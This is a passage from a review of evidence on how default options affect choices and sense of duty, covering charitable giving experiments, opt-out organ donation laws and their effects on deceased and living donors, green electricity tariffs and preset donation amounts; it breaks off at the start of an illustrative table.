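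So a default reveals something about the opinions of the person who set it, and people pick this up. Following it can then be sensible, much like taking advice, if that person is well informed and means well. A default can therefore also convey a view about duty without anybody stating one.

*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, added a condition in which the policymaker set no default. Participants drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitudes even then. They saw having no default as more like not enrolling people by default than like enrolling them by default. Not enrolling people by default is also a policy that somebody chooses, but it apparently looks more like having no policy, so it may get less scrutiny.

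### A default as a sign of what others do

People might take a default as a recommendation from the person who set it, or as a sign of what everybody else does or approves of. Everett, Caviola and colleagues (2015) tested the second possibility in *Doing good by doing nothing?*. They recruited Americans online, paid them 50 cents for a short task and offered them another 50 cents to keep or give to charity. The default was to keep the bonus for half of the participants and to donate it for the other half.

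Afterwards participants estimated how many others would donate and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that most people believe others should donate. The table shows figures for the group whose default was to keep the money before each slash, and for the group whose default was to donate after it.

| Charity and design | Participants | Donated (%) | Expected others to donate (%) | Most people think others should donate (1–7) |
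|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-poverty charity, default stated in words | 177 | 20 / 35 | 38 / 50 | 4.16 / 5.01 |
| Greenpeace, default stated in words | 150 | 11 / 23 | 33 / 41 | 4.08 / 4.43 |
| Anti-poverty charity, box already ticked | 143 | 19 / 81 (as reported) | 33 / 47 | 3.94 / 4.73 |

When Everett and colleagues stated the default in words, everyone had to click an answer, though those who rejected the default had to confirm on another page. The default still raised donations by 12 to 15 percentage points. The ticked box seems to have had a far larger effect, but the 81 and 19 percent given in the abstract cannot be the shares of each group who donated. With groups of about 70, those rates would produce a chi-square statistic of roughly 54, and the paper reports 19.44. The two percentages add up to 100, so they may be each group's share of all donors. In that case about 43 percent donated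 when donating was the default and about 10 percent when it was not, which fits the reported statistic and would still be a large effect.

In all three experiments, participants expected more people to donate when donating was the default, and the difference was reliable. The default also raised their sense of what others approve of, but for Greenpeace that difference was small enough to be chance. Everett and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the default's effect came through these beliefs. Beliefs about what others would do accounted for part of the effect in both experiments with the anti-poverty charity, but not in the one with Greenpeace. Beliefs about what others approve of accounted for part of it only in the first. With the ticked box, the default also had a sizeable effect that beliefs about norms did not explain.

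A weakness of these analyses is that participants answered the questions about norms after deciding what to do with the money. Someone who has just given away 50 cents may conclude that most people would do the same, in which case the donation produced the belief.

In a fourth experiment, Everett and colleagues told 136 people about a fictional Swedish scheme that gives 5 percent of each taxpayer's income to charity. Half read that Swedes are in the scheme unless they opt out, and half that they must opt in. Participants then divided a real dollar between themselves and a charity. Those who had read about the opt-out scheme gave 43 cents on average, and the others gave 29. Neither effort nor loss aversion explains the difference, since the participants had no default to switch away from. Those who read about the opt-out scheme may have concluded that giving is normal, but Everett and colleagues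 did not measure norms in this experiment. When asked whether they would support such a policy at home, participants did not favor the opt-out version, averaging 4.26 out of 7 for opt-out and 4.40 for opt-in.

### Ordinary decency or exceptional sacrifice

A person can think that most people donate, and that most people approve of donating, without thinking she owes anyone a donation. Davidai, Gilovich and Ross (2012), in *The Meaning of Default Options for Potential Organ Donors*, came closer to the question of duty. They proposed that a default changes what an act means, so that becoming an organ donor looks generous under opt-in but looks like something any decent person does under opt-out.

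Davidai and colleagues first asked Americans to judge people's decisions about organ donation under either an opt-in or an opt-out system. Participants saw agreeing to donate as a more substantial act under opt-in, and declining as a greater failure of responsibility under opt-out. The researchers found the same pattern among people living in Germany, which has an opt-in system, and Austria, which has an opt-out one.

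Americans in the last study rated good deeds, including organ donation, that demand varying amounts of effort and sacrifice. The researchers used the ratings to place the deeds along a scale. In an opt-in country, donating one's organs fell close to leaving half of one's wealth to charity. In an opt-out country, the same donation fell between letting someone go ahead in a queue and volunteering some time to help the poor.

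This is the most striking evidence that a default can make people see an act as ordinary decency rather than sacrifice. However, some of the shift may come from sensible inferences about the people involved. Donors in an opt-in country and refusers in an opt-out country have both acted on their choice, while people who stay with the default may never have thought about it or got round to the form. Observers could therefore judge the opt-in donor more generous and the opt-out refuser less responsible without changing their minds about what anyone owes. There was a similar problem with the case of John the tennis player, because people who read only that he kept quiet thought he had intended the harm less.

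*Underlying Wishes and Nudged Choices* supports this reading. In three studies, Americans and Europeans judged how likely it was that a dead person on the donor register had truly wished to donate. They thought this more likely if the person had registered under opt-in, or under a system that made everyone choose, than if the law had registered people by default. This held for participants from both opt-in and opt-out countries. The finding matters in practice because families can and do overrule the register.

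Not everyone takes the meaning that Davidai and colleagues describe. *If I donate my organs it's a gift* reports what people said about their own plans under an opt-out law. Some who had actively registered as donors still saw donation as ordinary decency, comparing it to recycling paper or dropping things off at a charity shop and calling it simply the right thing to do. The rest of the title, "if you take them it's theft", expresses the opposite reaction, that presumed consent turns a gift into a confiscation.

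### Asking people what they themselves should do

Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, asked 1,582 people in Germany to imagine a country with either an opt-in or an opt-out system for organ donation, and to rate their agreement with statements such as "I would feel that I should also be an organ donor after my death". Agreement was about a third of a point higher under opt-out, on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference is reliable but small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation going by the reported standard errors.

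Even this may overstate what the default itself does. In the scenario, 40 percent of people were registered in the opt-in country and 99 percent in the opt-out country, as in real life. Participants could have felt more obliged because nearly everyone else was a donor, whatever the default. In another experiment, with 1,721 Germans and Austrians, Güntürkün and colleagues varied the default and the registration rate separately, but they measured reputation, not duty.

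That experiment bears on the idea that opting in looks heroic. In a survey, Austrians had expected less social approval for donating than Germans did, which fits the idea that donation seems more ordinary under opt-out. But when the researchers assigned the policy at random, it made almost no difference to how much approval people expected, so the gap between the countries may have another cause. Expecting approval is also not quite the same as seeing an act as a great sacrifice, so the result weakens the account of Davidai and colleagues without refuting it.

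A default can also make people less willing to help in ways it doesn't cover. In the experiment with 1,721 people, those who imagined an opt-out country were less willing to give a kidney or part of their liver while alive to a friend, a distant relative or a stranger. Their willingness was about 0.2 points lower on the seven-point scale, but it was no lower for close family. This seems to be partly because people think the system already supplies enough organs. In the German experiment, opt-out raised that belief by 0.8 points, more than twice its effect on the feeling that one should be a donor. Telling participants about a shortage weakened the belief and made them more willing to donate to strangers.

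### How far defaults move choices

There is much more evidence about choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people, though a single study supplied 41,952 of them. Opt-out defaults increased uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations compared with opt-in defaults (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 sets that recorded a yes-or-no choice, the average increase was about 27 percentage points.

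Results varied widely around the average. Forty-six showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed an effect in the opposite direction. About 98 percent of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller effects on environmental choices. Whether the choice benefited the chooser or somebody else made no detectable difference, which suggests that defaults also influence decisions that are not self-interested.

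Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two trained raters judge how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each of the three explanations. Defaults had larger effects where the design suggested a recommendation or made the default look like the status quo, though the status quo result became doubtful in a stricter analysis. Ease made no difference, but few of the studies made switching harder or easier, so effort may still matter. The ratings are also guesses about what participants thought, and they left most of the variation in effects unexplained.

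Pooled estimates like this are too high if journals mainly publish positive results, and a dispute over nudges in general has made researchers more suspicious of such estimates. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 440 effects from over 200 studies and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of selective publication, and the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that give people information, it fell from 0.25 to zero.

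Defaults belong to a group of nudges that change the structure of a choice. This group had the largest average effect before correction, at 0.58, but the average fell to 0.12 afterwards, with an interval from zero to 0.43, and the data fitted a real effect and no effect about equally well. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. It is therefore unclear whether this group of nudges works on average. The estimate for nudges towards helping others fell from 0.32 to zero, though the evidence was again inconclusive when they used only the most precise results. Maier and colleagues add that some nudges may work even where the average is zero.

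Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They still named defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but they relied on the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so this is not independent support. That analysis does look different from the wider literature, though. One of the corrections, trim and fill, estimates which results are missing and adds them. It cut the average for nudges in general to 0.08 but raised the average for defaults from 0.68 to 0.80, because the missing results seemed to be large. Such tests are unreliable when effects vary this much. A later pooled analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, put the effect of defaults at 0.58, but from only 14 results and with an interval from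 0.17 to 1.00.

Effects are also smaller outside academic journals. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who obtained the full records of 126 trials by two American nudge units, covering 23 million people. Nudges in published studies had raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points on average, while those in the units' trials raised it by 1.4. The comparison covers many kinds of nudge, so it doesn't give a figure for defaults.

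### Choices and duties compared

It seems that defaults often change choices a good deal, probably more than most other nudges do, and that the average effect of 27 points is a poor guide to any particular case. Some of the effect comes from people reading a default as advice or as a sign of what is normal.

The evidence that a default changes what people think they owe is far weaker than the evidence that it changes what they choose. McKenzie and colleagues showed that people infer what a policymaker thinks others ought to do, and Everett and colleagues measured what participants thought others believed, but neither is a judgment of one's own duty. Davidai and colleagues found large shifts in how people see an act, but mostly in judgments about other people in imagined countries, where inferences about motive could account for some of the shift. When Güntürkün and colleagues asked people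 about themselves, the difference was a third of a point, and they had changed the registration rate along with the default. Most of this work also concerns organ donation, which requires no sacrifice from the donor while alive. A default could well have less influence on duties that people have already thought hard about, or more on unfamiliar ones, where they have little else to go on.

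## Organ donation: what opt-out laws changed and what they did not

A sense of duty is hard to observe, but organ donation leaves official records, so researchers can check whether a change of default altered more than what people say. They have measured three outcomes that people often confuse in public debate. Hypothetical consent is what people say they would choose when a researcher describes a registration form. Registered status is whether someone legally counts as a donor, and under opt-out everyone who has never refused does. Organs recovered are those surgeons remove for transplant, and only these help patients.

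### What people say they would choose

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new American state. One group read that residents were not donors by default, and another read that they were. Both could confirm or change their status with a mouse click. A third group had to choose with no default. Consent was 42 percent under opt-in, 82 percent under opt-out and 79 percent with no default. Because the last two rates were so close, the opt-in default seems to have lowered consent more than the opt-out default raised it. Johnson and Goldstein argued that opt-in puts the trouble of changing status on what appears to be the majority.

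Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study, *Defaults versus framing*, in which 1,446 Americans answered one of the three original versions. Consent was 62.5 percent under opt-in, 73.5 percent under opt-out and 69.7 percent with no default. The effect appeared again, but the gap between opt-in and opt-out was 11 points instead of 40. The odds of consenting were 1.67 times as high under opt-out as under opt-in, compared with 5.93 times in the original. Telling other participants that their consent would lapse after three years made no reliable difference.

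Later in the same session, the same people said whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys. Although little was at stake for them, the default had no overall effect (61.1 percent agreed under opt-in and 60.5 percent under opt-out).

### Who counts as a donor

The gap between countries is far larger than either experiment would suggest. Among the European countries that Johnson and Goldstein compared, the share of people who counted as donors under opt-in was 4 percent in Denmark, 12 in Germany, 17 in the United Kingdom and 28 in the Netherlands. Under opt-out it was 86 percent in Sweden and at least 98 percent in Austria, Belgium, France, Hungary, Poland and Portugal. The lowest opt-out country was almost 60 percentage points above the highest opt-in one. Persuasion did not change the consent rate in the Netherlands, which sent more than 12 million letters to a population of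 15.8 million when it created its register in 1998.

These percentages measure different things, however. The Danish figure counts people who signed up, while the Austrian one counts everyone who did not refuse, including people who have never heard of the rule. A rate of 99 percent therefore mostly reflects people who never stated a choice. Molina-Pérez, Rodríguez-Arias and Delgado (2022), in *Differential impact of opt-in, opt-out policies on deceased organ donation rates*, report that fewer than 0.5 percent of the French population were on the refusal register by 2017, although it was the main legal way to object. They also cite a review in which people in opt-out countries knew less about their own country's rule than people in opt-in countries.

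*Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) uses a simple model from the economists Alberto Abadie and Sebastien Gay that shows whose status the default decides. Let v be how much a person prefers being a donor to not being one, and let c be the trouble of recording a choice. Under opt-in, only people with v above c sign up, and under opt-out, only people with v below −c refuse, so the default settles the status of everyone whose v lies between −c and c. Within this group, an opt-out law correctly records people who mildly want to donate, but wrongly records as donors people who mildly want not to. In a German survey that Felder and Abbasi cite, 17 percent of people wanted to donate but had not formally said so. Johnson and Goldstein recognised both kinds of error, willing donors whom nobody identifies and people who become donors against their wishes.

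### Whether surgeons recover more organs

Johnson and Goldstein also compared the number of deceased donors per million people in each country between 1991 and 2001. After adjusting for transplant infrastructure, education and religion, they estimated 14.1 donors per million under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out, a difference of about 16 percent. An earlier comparison for 1999, which included more of Eastern Europe, found rates of 10.8 and 16.9. Both differences are small compared with the gap in registered status, which was more than 80 percentage points between the average opt-in country and the average opt-out one.

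Either estimate would still mean many lives saved, if the law caused the difference. But opt-out countries differ from opt-in ones in other ways. In Felder and Abbasi's sample, most people are Catholic in 10 of the 16 countries that had opt-out throughout, but in only 2 of the 10 with opt-in. All five common-law countries, including the United States and Ireland, have opt-in. A statistical model can adjust for such differences only as far as researchers have measured them.

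A better method is to follow the same country before and after it changes its law. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (*Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, 2024) did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, using records up to 2022. They modelled each country's deceased donors as a steady yearly trend, with a possible jump when the law changed and another during the pandemic. The odds that a person became a donor rose by about 2.7 percent a year whatever the law, and fell by about 20 percent in the pandemic. The change of law was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the odds, with a plausible range from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise. The 16 percent rise that Johnson and Goldstein's comparison suggests is well outside that range. Donations also did not grow faster after the switch, as they might have if the law needed time to work.

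These results cover only five countries. Dallacker and colleagues found 39 that had switched to opt-out by the end of 2019, but they excluded most because the switch came before reliable records began, and some because doctors were already presuming consent before the law changed. Their model also has no comparison group. It uses each country's earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the new law, so it would miss a benefit that offset a slowdown from some other cause.

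Güntürkün and colleagues compared 6 countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. They subtracted the change in donor rates in the opt-in countries from the change over the same years in the countries that switched, a method called difference-in-differences. The result is the effect of the law, provided that donor rates in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

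On average, opt-out added 1.21 deceased donors per million people a year. That is a rise of 7 percent, but it could easily be chance (P = 0.213). Living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 percent (P = 0.026). The results for single countries vary a great deal:

| Country | Start of opt-out | Deceased donors per million | Living donors per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | January 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
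| Argentina | December 2005 | +5.22* | −4.90 |
| Wales | December 2015 | +4.92* | −3.64 |
| England | May 2020 | −3.25* | −7.41* |
| Netherlands | July 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20* |
| Scotland | March 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55* |
| Average | | +1.21 | −4.59* |

\* The 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero.

Wales gained almost 5 deceased donors per million and England lost more than 3, though the two countries have similar laws and share a transplant service. The most obvious difference is that England switched to opt-out in the first months of the pandemic, when hospitals everywhere were recovering fewer organs. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of the pandemic only if it affected donation equally in the countries that switched and those that did not.

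The simple average of the country estimates reproduces the published averages, so we can group the estimates by when each country switched to opt-out. The three countries that switched before the pandemic gained about 3.2 deceased donors per million on average, and the three that switched during it lost about 0.7. The overall average of 1.21 therefore combines two quite different groups. Three pre-pandemic switches are too few to establish that opt-out works in normal times, especially as Slovakia gained nothing.

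### Fewer living donors

A fall in living donation can cancel the gain from deceased donors. A deceased donor yields about 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys, so 1.21 more deceased donors per million people would supply about 2 more kidneys. If the missing living donors would all have given a kidney, their absence would mean more than 4 fewer kidneys per million. Kidneys from living donors also tend to work better, and patients who get them live longer.

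The evidence for this loss is weaker than the average implies. The estimate is negative in all six countries but statistically reliable only in England, the Netherlands and Scotland, the three that switched during the pandemic. Güntürkün and colleagues report that the pattern kept the same direction when they excluded 2020 to 2023. Those years cover the whole period after the switch in these three countries, so the check can only concern Slovakia, Argentina and Wales. For each of those countries alone, the interval runs from a large fall to a possible rise.

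According to Güntürkün and colleagues, opt-out laws for deceased donation discourage living donation mainly because people believe that opt-out already supplies enough organs. Their four follow-up studies show what strengthens or weakens that belief.

- In a survey of 435 people, Austrians, who live under opt-out, were more inclined than Germans to think that existing donors covered the need, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to donate outside the close family.
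- In the experiment with 1,721 Germans and Austrians, the researchers told participants that either 15 or 85 percent of people in the imagined country were on the register. The high figure did most to make supply seem sufficient, and opt-out clearly reduced willingness to donate only when the figure was high.
- Among the 1,582 Germans, the reminder of the shortage weakened the belief more under opt-out than under opt-in.
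- In Switzerland, which had voted for opt-out but not yet introduced it, 1,225 people imagined the new law in force. Those who read that it would not solve the shortage expected about 9 points fewer people to be on the register, and were less likely to think that supply would be sufficient.

The belief therefore changes with what people hear about registration, which is the outcome that defaults change most. Governments that advertise a high registration rate may lead potential living donors to think they are not needed.

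The link from this belief to behaviour is weaker. The realistic message in the Swiss experiment changed what people expected, but their willingness to donate was about the same as in the group that read no extra message. In the experiments, only donations outside the close family fell. These made up about 10 percent of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–20 and 7 percent in the United States in 2021. Even if all of them had stopped, living donation would have fallen by about a tenth, not the measured 29 percent. Most of the fall must have another cause, such as the pandemic or responses by doctors, patients and relatives that the experiments did not capture.

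Felder and Abbasi, who published in the same month, offer a different explanation, in which relatives respond to the real supply of organs. Let u be what a kidney is worth to the patient, α the weight between 0 and 1 that a healthy relative gives to it, l the relative's own loss from donating, and p the patient's chance of getting a kidney from a dead donor. The relative will donate if

αu − l ≥ pαu, or equivalently αu(1 − p) ≥ l

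Suppose αu is 10 and l is 4.5. At p = 0.5, the left side of the second form is 5, so the relative donates. At p = 0.6, it is 4, so the relative waits. Doctors may reason the same way. In Spain, which has the world's highest rate of deceased donation, a survey found that 83 percent of patients on the waiting list had not heard that living donation was an option.

To estimate the size of this effect, Felder and Abbasi used deaths from accidents and violence, which increase the supply of deceased donors' organs and, they assume, affect living donation in no other way. In 22 countries, each extra kidney from a deceased donor was associated with 0.36 fewer from living donors. They also estimate that opt-out countries transplant about 6.9 more kidneys per million people from deceased donors and 5.0 fewer from living donors. Multiplying 6.9 by 0.36 gives 2.5, so the larger supply explains about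 half of the shortfall in living donation.

On these figures, deceased donation does crowd out some living donation, but patients still gain more kidneys than they lose. This effect is too small to explain the fall in living donors that Güntürkün and colleagues found. An extra 1.21 deceased donors would supply about 2 kidneys. At 0.36 living donors lost per kidney, that predicts a fall of less than 1 living donor, not 4.59. If the larger fall is genuine, people must be reacting to the law or its publicity, because the supply barely changed.

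### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of countries. Dallacker and colleagues and Güntürkün and colleagues both study the effect of switching to opt-out, but only Argentina and Wales are among the switching countries in both studies. Dallacker and colleagues included only countries that switched by the end of 2019, so that they would have at least three years of data after each switch. This excluded England, Scotland and the Netherlands, which switched during the pandemic. Güntürkün and colleagues included all three.

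Felder and Abbasi left out the United Kingdom because its nations have different laws and separate figures were not available. That left the Netherlands as the only country in their data that changed its law, which it did in 2020. They concluded that a before-and-after estimate would depend too heavily on that one case. Their figure of 6.9 kidneys is therefore a difference between countries that have long had different laws, and it shows the effect of the law only if the two groups do not differ in other ways that the study failed to measure. Felder and Abbasi suspect that religion influences which law a country adopts.

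The estimated gap between opt-out and other countries also depends on the statistical controls. Without controls, opt-out countries in Felder and Abbasi's data carry out about 7 more transplants from dead donors per million people. Controlling for health spending and religion raises the difference to more than 9. A comparison of the wealthy OECD countries, which Dallacker and colleagues cite, controlled for a different set of social and economic factors and found no reliable difference in deceased donation, but fewer living donors under opt-out. When Dallacker and colleagues added stroke deaths to their own model, more such deaths were associated with fewer donors. They think stroke deaths are unlikely to reduce donation, since many donors die of strokes, and that the association reflects two trends, with strokes becoming rarer as donation became more common.

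Based on these studies, changing the law alone is unlikely to greatly increase the number of organs recovered. A modest rise is possible, perhaps about as large as the one in Wales if a country prepares well. Opt-out countries have fewer living donors in several data sets, but the evidence that switching to opt-out causes the fall comes mainly from three countries in unusual years.

### Between the register and the operating theatre

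Someone listed as a donor on the register may never become one, because doctors usually consult the family first. Molina-Pérez and colleagues worked out when the default can make a difference. The person who died may have agreed to donate, refused or said nothing, and the family may be in favour, opposed or without a view, which makes nine combinations. The default decides the outcome only when neither the person nor the family has expressed a preference. In the other eight combinations, a stated preference settles the matter, so the outcome is the same under opt-in and opt-out.

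Using data from more than 20 countries, Molina-Pérez and colleagues found that this happens in 0 to 5 percent of cases where doctors could recover organs. An article about the study in The Conversation gives a range of 0 to 2 percent for Germany, Denmark, Finland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Typically, the family could not decide, doctors could not find the family in time, or the person had no relatives.

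Family decisions make the results of opt-in and opt-out systems more alike. Relatives add donors under opt-in by consenting for some people who never registered, and remove donors under opt-out by refusing for some who never objected. Governments that expect a large gain from opt-out are comparing the two systems as they would work if families had no say. Felder and Abbasi assume, by contrast, that families generally follow the legal default when the dead person left no instructions. If they are right, the law should matter much more than Molina-Pérez and colleagues calculate.

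Relatives can even overrule an explicit wish to donate. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, who worked on the study by Dallacker and colleagues, described a comparison of 54 countries to the German parliament's health committee. Nineteen of the opt-out countries also let people record a wish to donate, and in 15 of those 19 countries, doctors do not proceed if the family objects, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates*. Such vetoes reduce donation under both opt-in and opt-out systems.

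Opt-out can make a family's decision harder. The experiments on nudged choices found that people take presence on a register as weaker evidence of a wish to donate if the law put the person there. A widow who knows that her husband signed a donor card can tell the doctor what he wanted, but if he merely never objected, she has to guess. Dallacker and colleagues suggest that uncertain families are more likely to refuse. They recommend that opt-out countries encourage people to tell their relatives what they want, and that hospitals train staff to talk with families about donation.

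To recover organs, hospital staff must also identify a possible donor, keep the organs in good condition and find a surgeon in time. Spain introduced opt-out in 1979, but its donation rate began to rise only ten years later, after other changes, including a national network of transplant coordinators. In Germany, according to Hertwig, the share of people carrying a donor card grew from 22 to 40 percent between 2012 and 2022, while the donation rate fell. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review by Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, is more favourable to opt-out than Dallacker and colleagues are, but it too treats the law as one factor among many and stresses investment in procuring and transplanting organs.

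The range of 0 to 5 percent covers only the direct effect of the default. A new law may also get families talking, prompt hospitals to refer more possible donors and let doctors start preserving organs before they have reached the relatives. In Wales, more families agreed to donation after the law changed, and Molina-Pérez and colleagues mention growing concern about the organ shortage, trust in health staff and the training of specialist nurses as possible reasons. Indirect effects can also be harmful, as in Chile and Brazil, where opt-out laws provoked a backlash.

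### The law in late 2026

England and the Netherlands have had opt-out laws since 2020. Both began with a "soft" version, in which the family can still prevent donation. Slovakia went further by limiting the family's veto in 2017, as did Argentina in 2018.

Swiss voters approved opt-out in May 2022, and both 2025 studies of living donation expected it to take effect in 2026, but it has taken longer. Swisstransplant (2026), the national organ donation foundation, still described the rule as in sight, and Vaterland's *Liechtenstein wartet Organspende-Reform der Schweiz ab* reported that neighbouring Liechtenstein was waiting for the Swiss reform. Switzerland had 185 deceased donors in 2025, or about 21 per million people. Felder and Abbasi predict that opt-out will bring 6.9 more kidney transplants per million from deceased donors and 2.5 fewer from living ones, a net gain of about 39 kidneys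 a year. They expect the average wait for a kidney to fall from 949 days to 865. Güntürkün and colleagues estimate a much smaller gain in deceased donors, which the loss of living donors could outweigh. Because Switzerland will switch outside the pandemic and has good records, it should provide a cleaner test than England did.

Germany still has an opt-in system. On 24 September 2026, its parliament debated a cross-party bill to introduce opt-out (Hausding, 2026, *Einführung der Widerspruchslösung bei der Organspende gefordert*, parliament's website). It was the third such attempt, and other members had a competing proposal, according to ntv's *Neuer Anlauf für Organspende per Widerspruchslösung* (2026). In taz, *Transplantationsgesetz im Bundestag* (2026) counted 250 members who wanted some change to the donation rules. After the debate, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Sachliche Debatte über Neuregelung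 der Organspende* (2026) called the outcome open.

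## Green energy and charitable giving: field evidence on defaults

Opt-out laws changed organ donor registration far more than the number of organs recovered, partly because several steps separate registration from a transplant. Fewer steps separate the choice from the outcome in energy contracts and charitable giving. A household on a green tariff pays for renewable power every month, and money given on a website goes to the charity. Companies and charities can also randomly assign customers and donors to different defaults, which governments do not do with organ donation laws.

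### Green tariffs

Some of the earliest evidence comes from Germany. CBSM's *Opting Out in Germany for Non-Renewable Energy* describes three communities that made renewable electricity the default and let customers switch to a cheaper, less green supply. Most customers in all three kept the default. But the communities had chosen this arrangement, so their residents may have been unusually keen on renewable power. Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2012) cite Pichert and Katsikopoulos's *Green defaults* (2008) as evidence that defaults can affect whether people choose green electricity.

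*Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs* (Ebeling and Lotz, 2015) reports a randomised trial involving almost 42,000 households on a German electricity supplier's website. The trial lasted five weeks, according to ScienceNordic. Some visitors had to select the green contract, which cost about $21 more a year, while others found it already selected and could deselect it. According to Ebeling (2013), in *Non-binding Defaults and Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, 7 percent of new customers bought green power in the first group and 69 percent in the second. These are shares of the people who signed a contract, not of all 42,000 households. Similar proportions of visitors signed up in both groups, so the more expensive default does not seem to have driven customers away.

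Support for the Green party in a customer's county predicted whether the customer bought green power when they had to opt in, but not when the green contract was preselected. A green contract was therefore a much weaker sign of a customer's politics under opt-out than under opt-in.

The best evidence on persistence comes from two Swiss suppliers that changed the default for existing customers, one in 2009 and the other in 2016. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021), in *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults*, analysed records of more than 200,000 households and 8,000 firms. Customers could choose conventional power, renewable power or a more expensive "renewable plus" package, and they got renewable power unless they opted out. The University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* gives the shares:

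| Supplier and customers | On conventional power before (%) | On conventional power after (%) | Still on the green tariff in year 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, households | 97 | 15 | 80 |
| A, small and medium-sized firms | 97 | 23 | 71 |
| B, households | 98.8 | 11 | – |
| B, small and medium-sized firms | 99.3 | 15.3 | – |

Nobody randomised these changes, but it is hard to think of anything else that could have moved four in five customers at once. Prices did change at the same time, though. According to Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2017), *Heterogeneity in the effects of green energy defaults*, the second supplier's average daytime price for households stayed at 0.29 francs per kilowatt-hour for renewable power from 2015 to 2016, but rose from 0.26 to 0.28 for conventional power. A household that used 4,000 kilowatt-hours at the day rate would have saved about 40 francs a year by opting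 out, compared with 120 francs at the old prices.

The price list also makes the result for firms less surprising. Liebe and colleagues had expected firms to be more sensitive to price than households. But a firm that did nothing paid the same daytime rate for renewable power in 2016 as it had for conventional power in 2015, 0.12 francs. Opting out would have cut that rate by about 8 percent, but the firm had no higher bill to prompt it to look for savings.

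Customers do not seem to have weighed the cost carefully. The new default raised the share of households on renewable power by 86 percentage points among the lightest users and by 82 among the heaviest, who had the most to save by switching back. Still, customers were not wholly indifferent. Among 1,498 who seem to have lived closest to a nuclear power station, 27 percent went back to conventional power, compared with 11 percent elsewhere.

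Green defaults have not worked everywhere. Löfgren and colleagues varied the default for people registering for an environmental conference, who could pay to offset the carbon emissions of their travel, and found no systematic effect. The participants probably already had firm preferences. Researchers at IIIEE, an institute at Lund University in Sweden, report a randomised experiment on green energy defaults in the United Kingdom whose results challenged most of the earlier laboratory evidence. They warn against generalising from one setting to another.

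### Whether customers wanted the tariff they had

Follow-up experiments by Ebeling and Lotz suggest that inattention alone does not explain why people kept the green contract. But customers can notice a default and keep it without wanting it. In *Nudging the Poor and the Rich*, Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert (2019) tested whether customers wanted their default in a Swiss city with a single electricity supplier. In 2013 the supplier replaced its one contract with five, ranging from cheap and less green to expensive and very green. It made the middle one the default and told customers by letter. Four years later, more than 75 percent of households still had it.

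Ghesla and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 11,989 households and got 1,362 complete responses. It listed the same five contracts with none preselected and asked which one the household would choose now. The researchers then compared each answer with the household's actual contract. Of the 892 respondents on the default, 275 (31%) chose it again, 371 chose a cheaper contract and 246 chose a greener one.

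Some of this mismatch is noise, because nothing depended on the answers. Among the 470 respondents who had already left the default, 40 percent also picked a different contract from the one they had, and most of them picked a greener one. People may have wanted to look greener in the survey than they were when paying. If so, more than 371 of those on the default could have preferred something cheaper. The mismatch was still much more common among respondents on the default, at 69 percent.

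Half of the default customers with a monthly income of up to 6,000 francs would have chosen a cheaper contract, compared with a third of those with more than 10,000. Ghesla and colleagues say that the default "acts like a hidden tax on the poor". The tax is small, because the default cost only about one centime more per kilowatt-hour than the cheapest contract. The default cut emissions, but they calculate that each tonne avoided cost consumers more than some recent estimates of the damage a tonne does.

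Most respondents said they had known they could choose, though many had never done so. When asked whether they had been unaware of the choice, they averaged 1.5 on a scale from 1 (does not apply) to 4 (fully applies). People were more likely to stay on the default if they had not informed themselves, found the choice complex, had put it off or saw the default as a recommendation. Poorer and less educated households reported all of these more often.

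### Suggested amounts on donation pages

*Defaults and Donations* (Altmann, Falk and colleagues, 2014; revised 2019) reports an 11-month experiment in 2012 and 2013 on Betterplace.org, Germany's largest website for charitable giving. Each visitor to a donation page saw €10, €20, €50 or zero already entered in the amount field, and those who saw zero had to type in a figure to give. The experiment covered 683,910 visits and 22,792 donations.

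Donors were more likely to give an amount if it was already entered. The share giving exactly €20 was about 10 percentage points higher when the page suggested €20 than when the field showed zero, and the equivalent increases for €10 and €50 were about 6 points. But the average raised per visit, including visits without a donation, hardly changed. It was €1.69 with no suggestion, €1.70 with €10, €1.68 with €20 and €1.77 with €50.

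A default can change many gifts without changing the total. Suppose that ten people give when the donation field is empty. Five give €10, three give €20 and two give €50, for a total of €210.

| Amount already entered | Give €10 | Give €20 | Give €50 | Donors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
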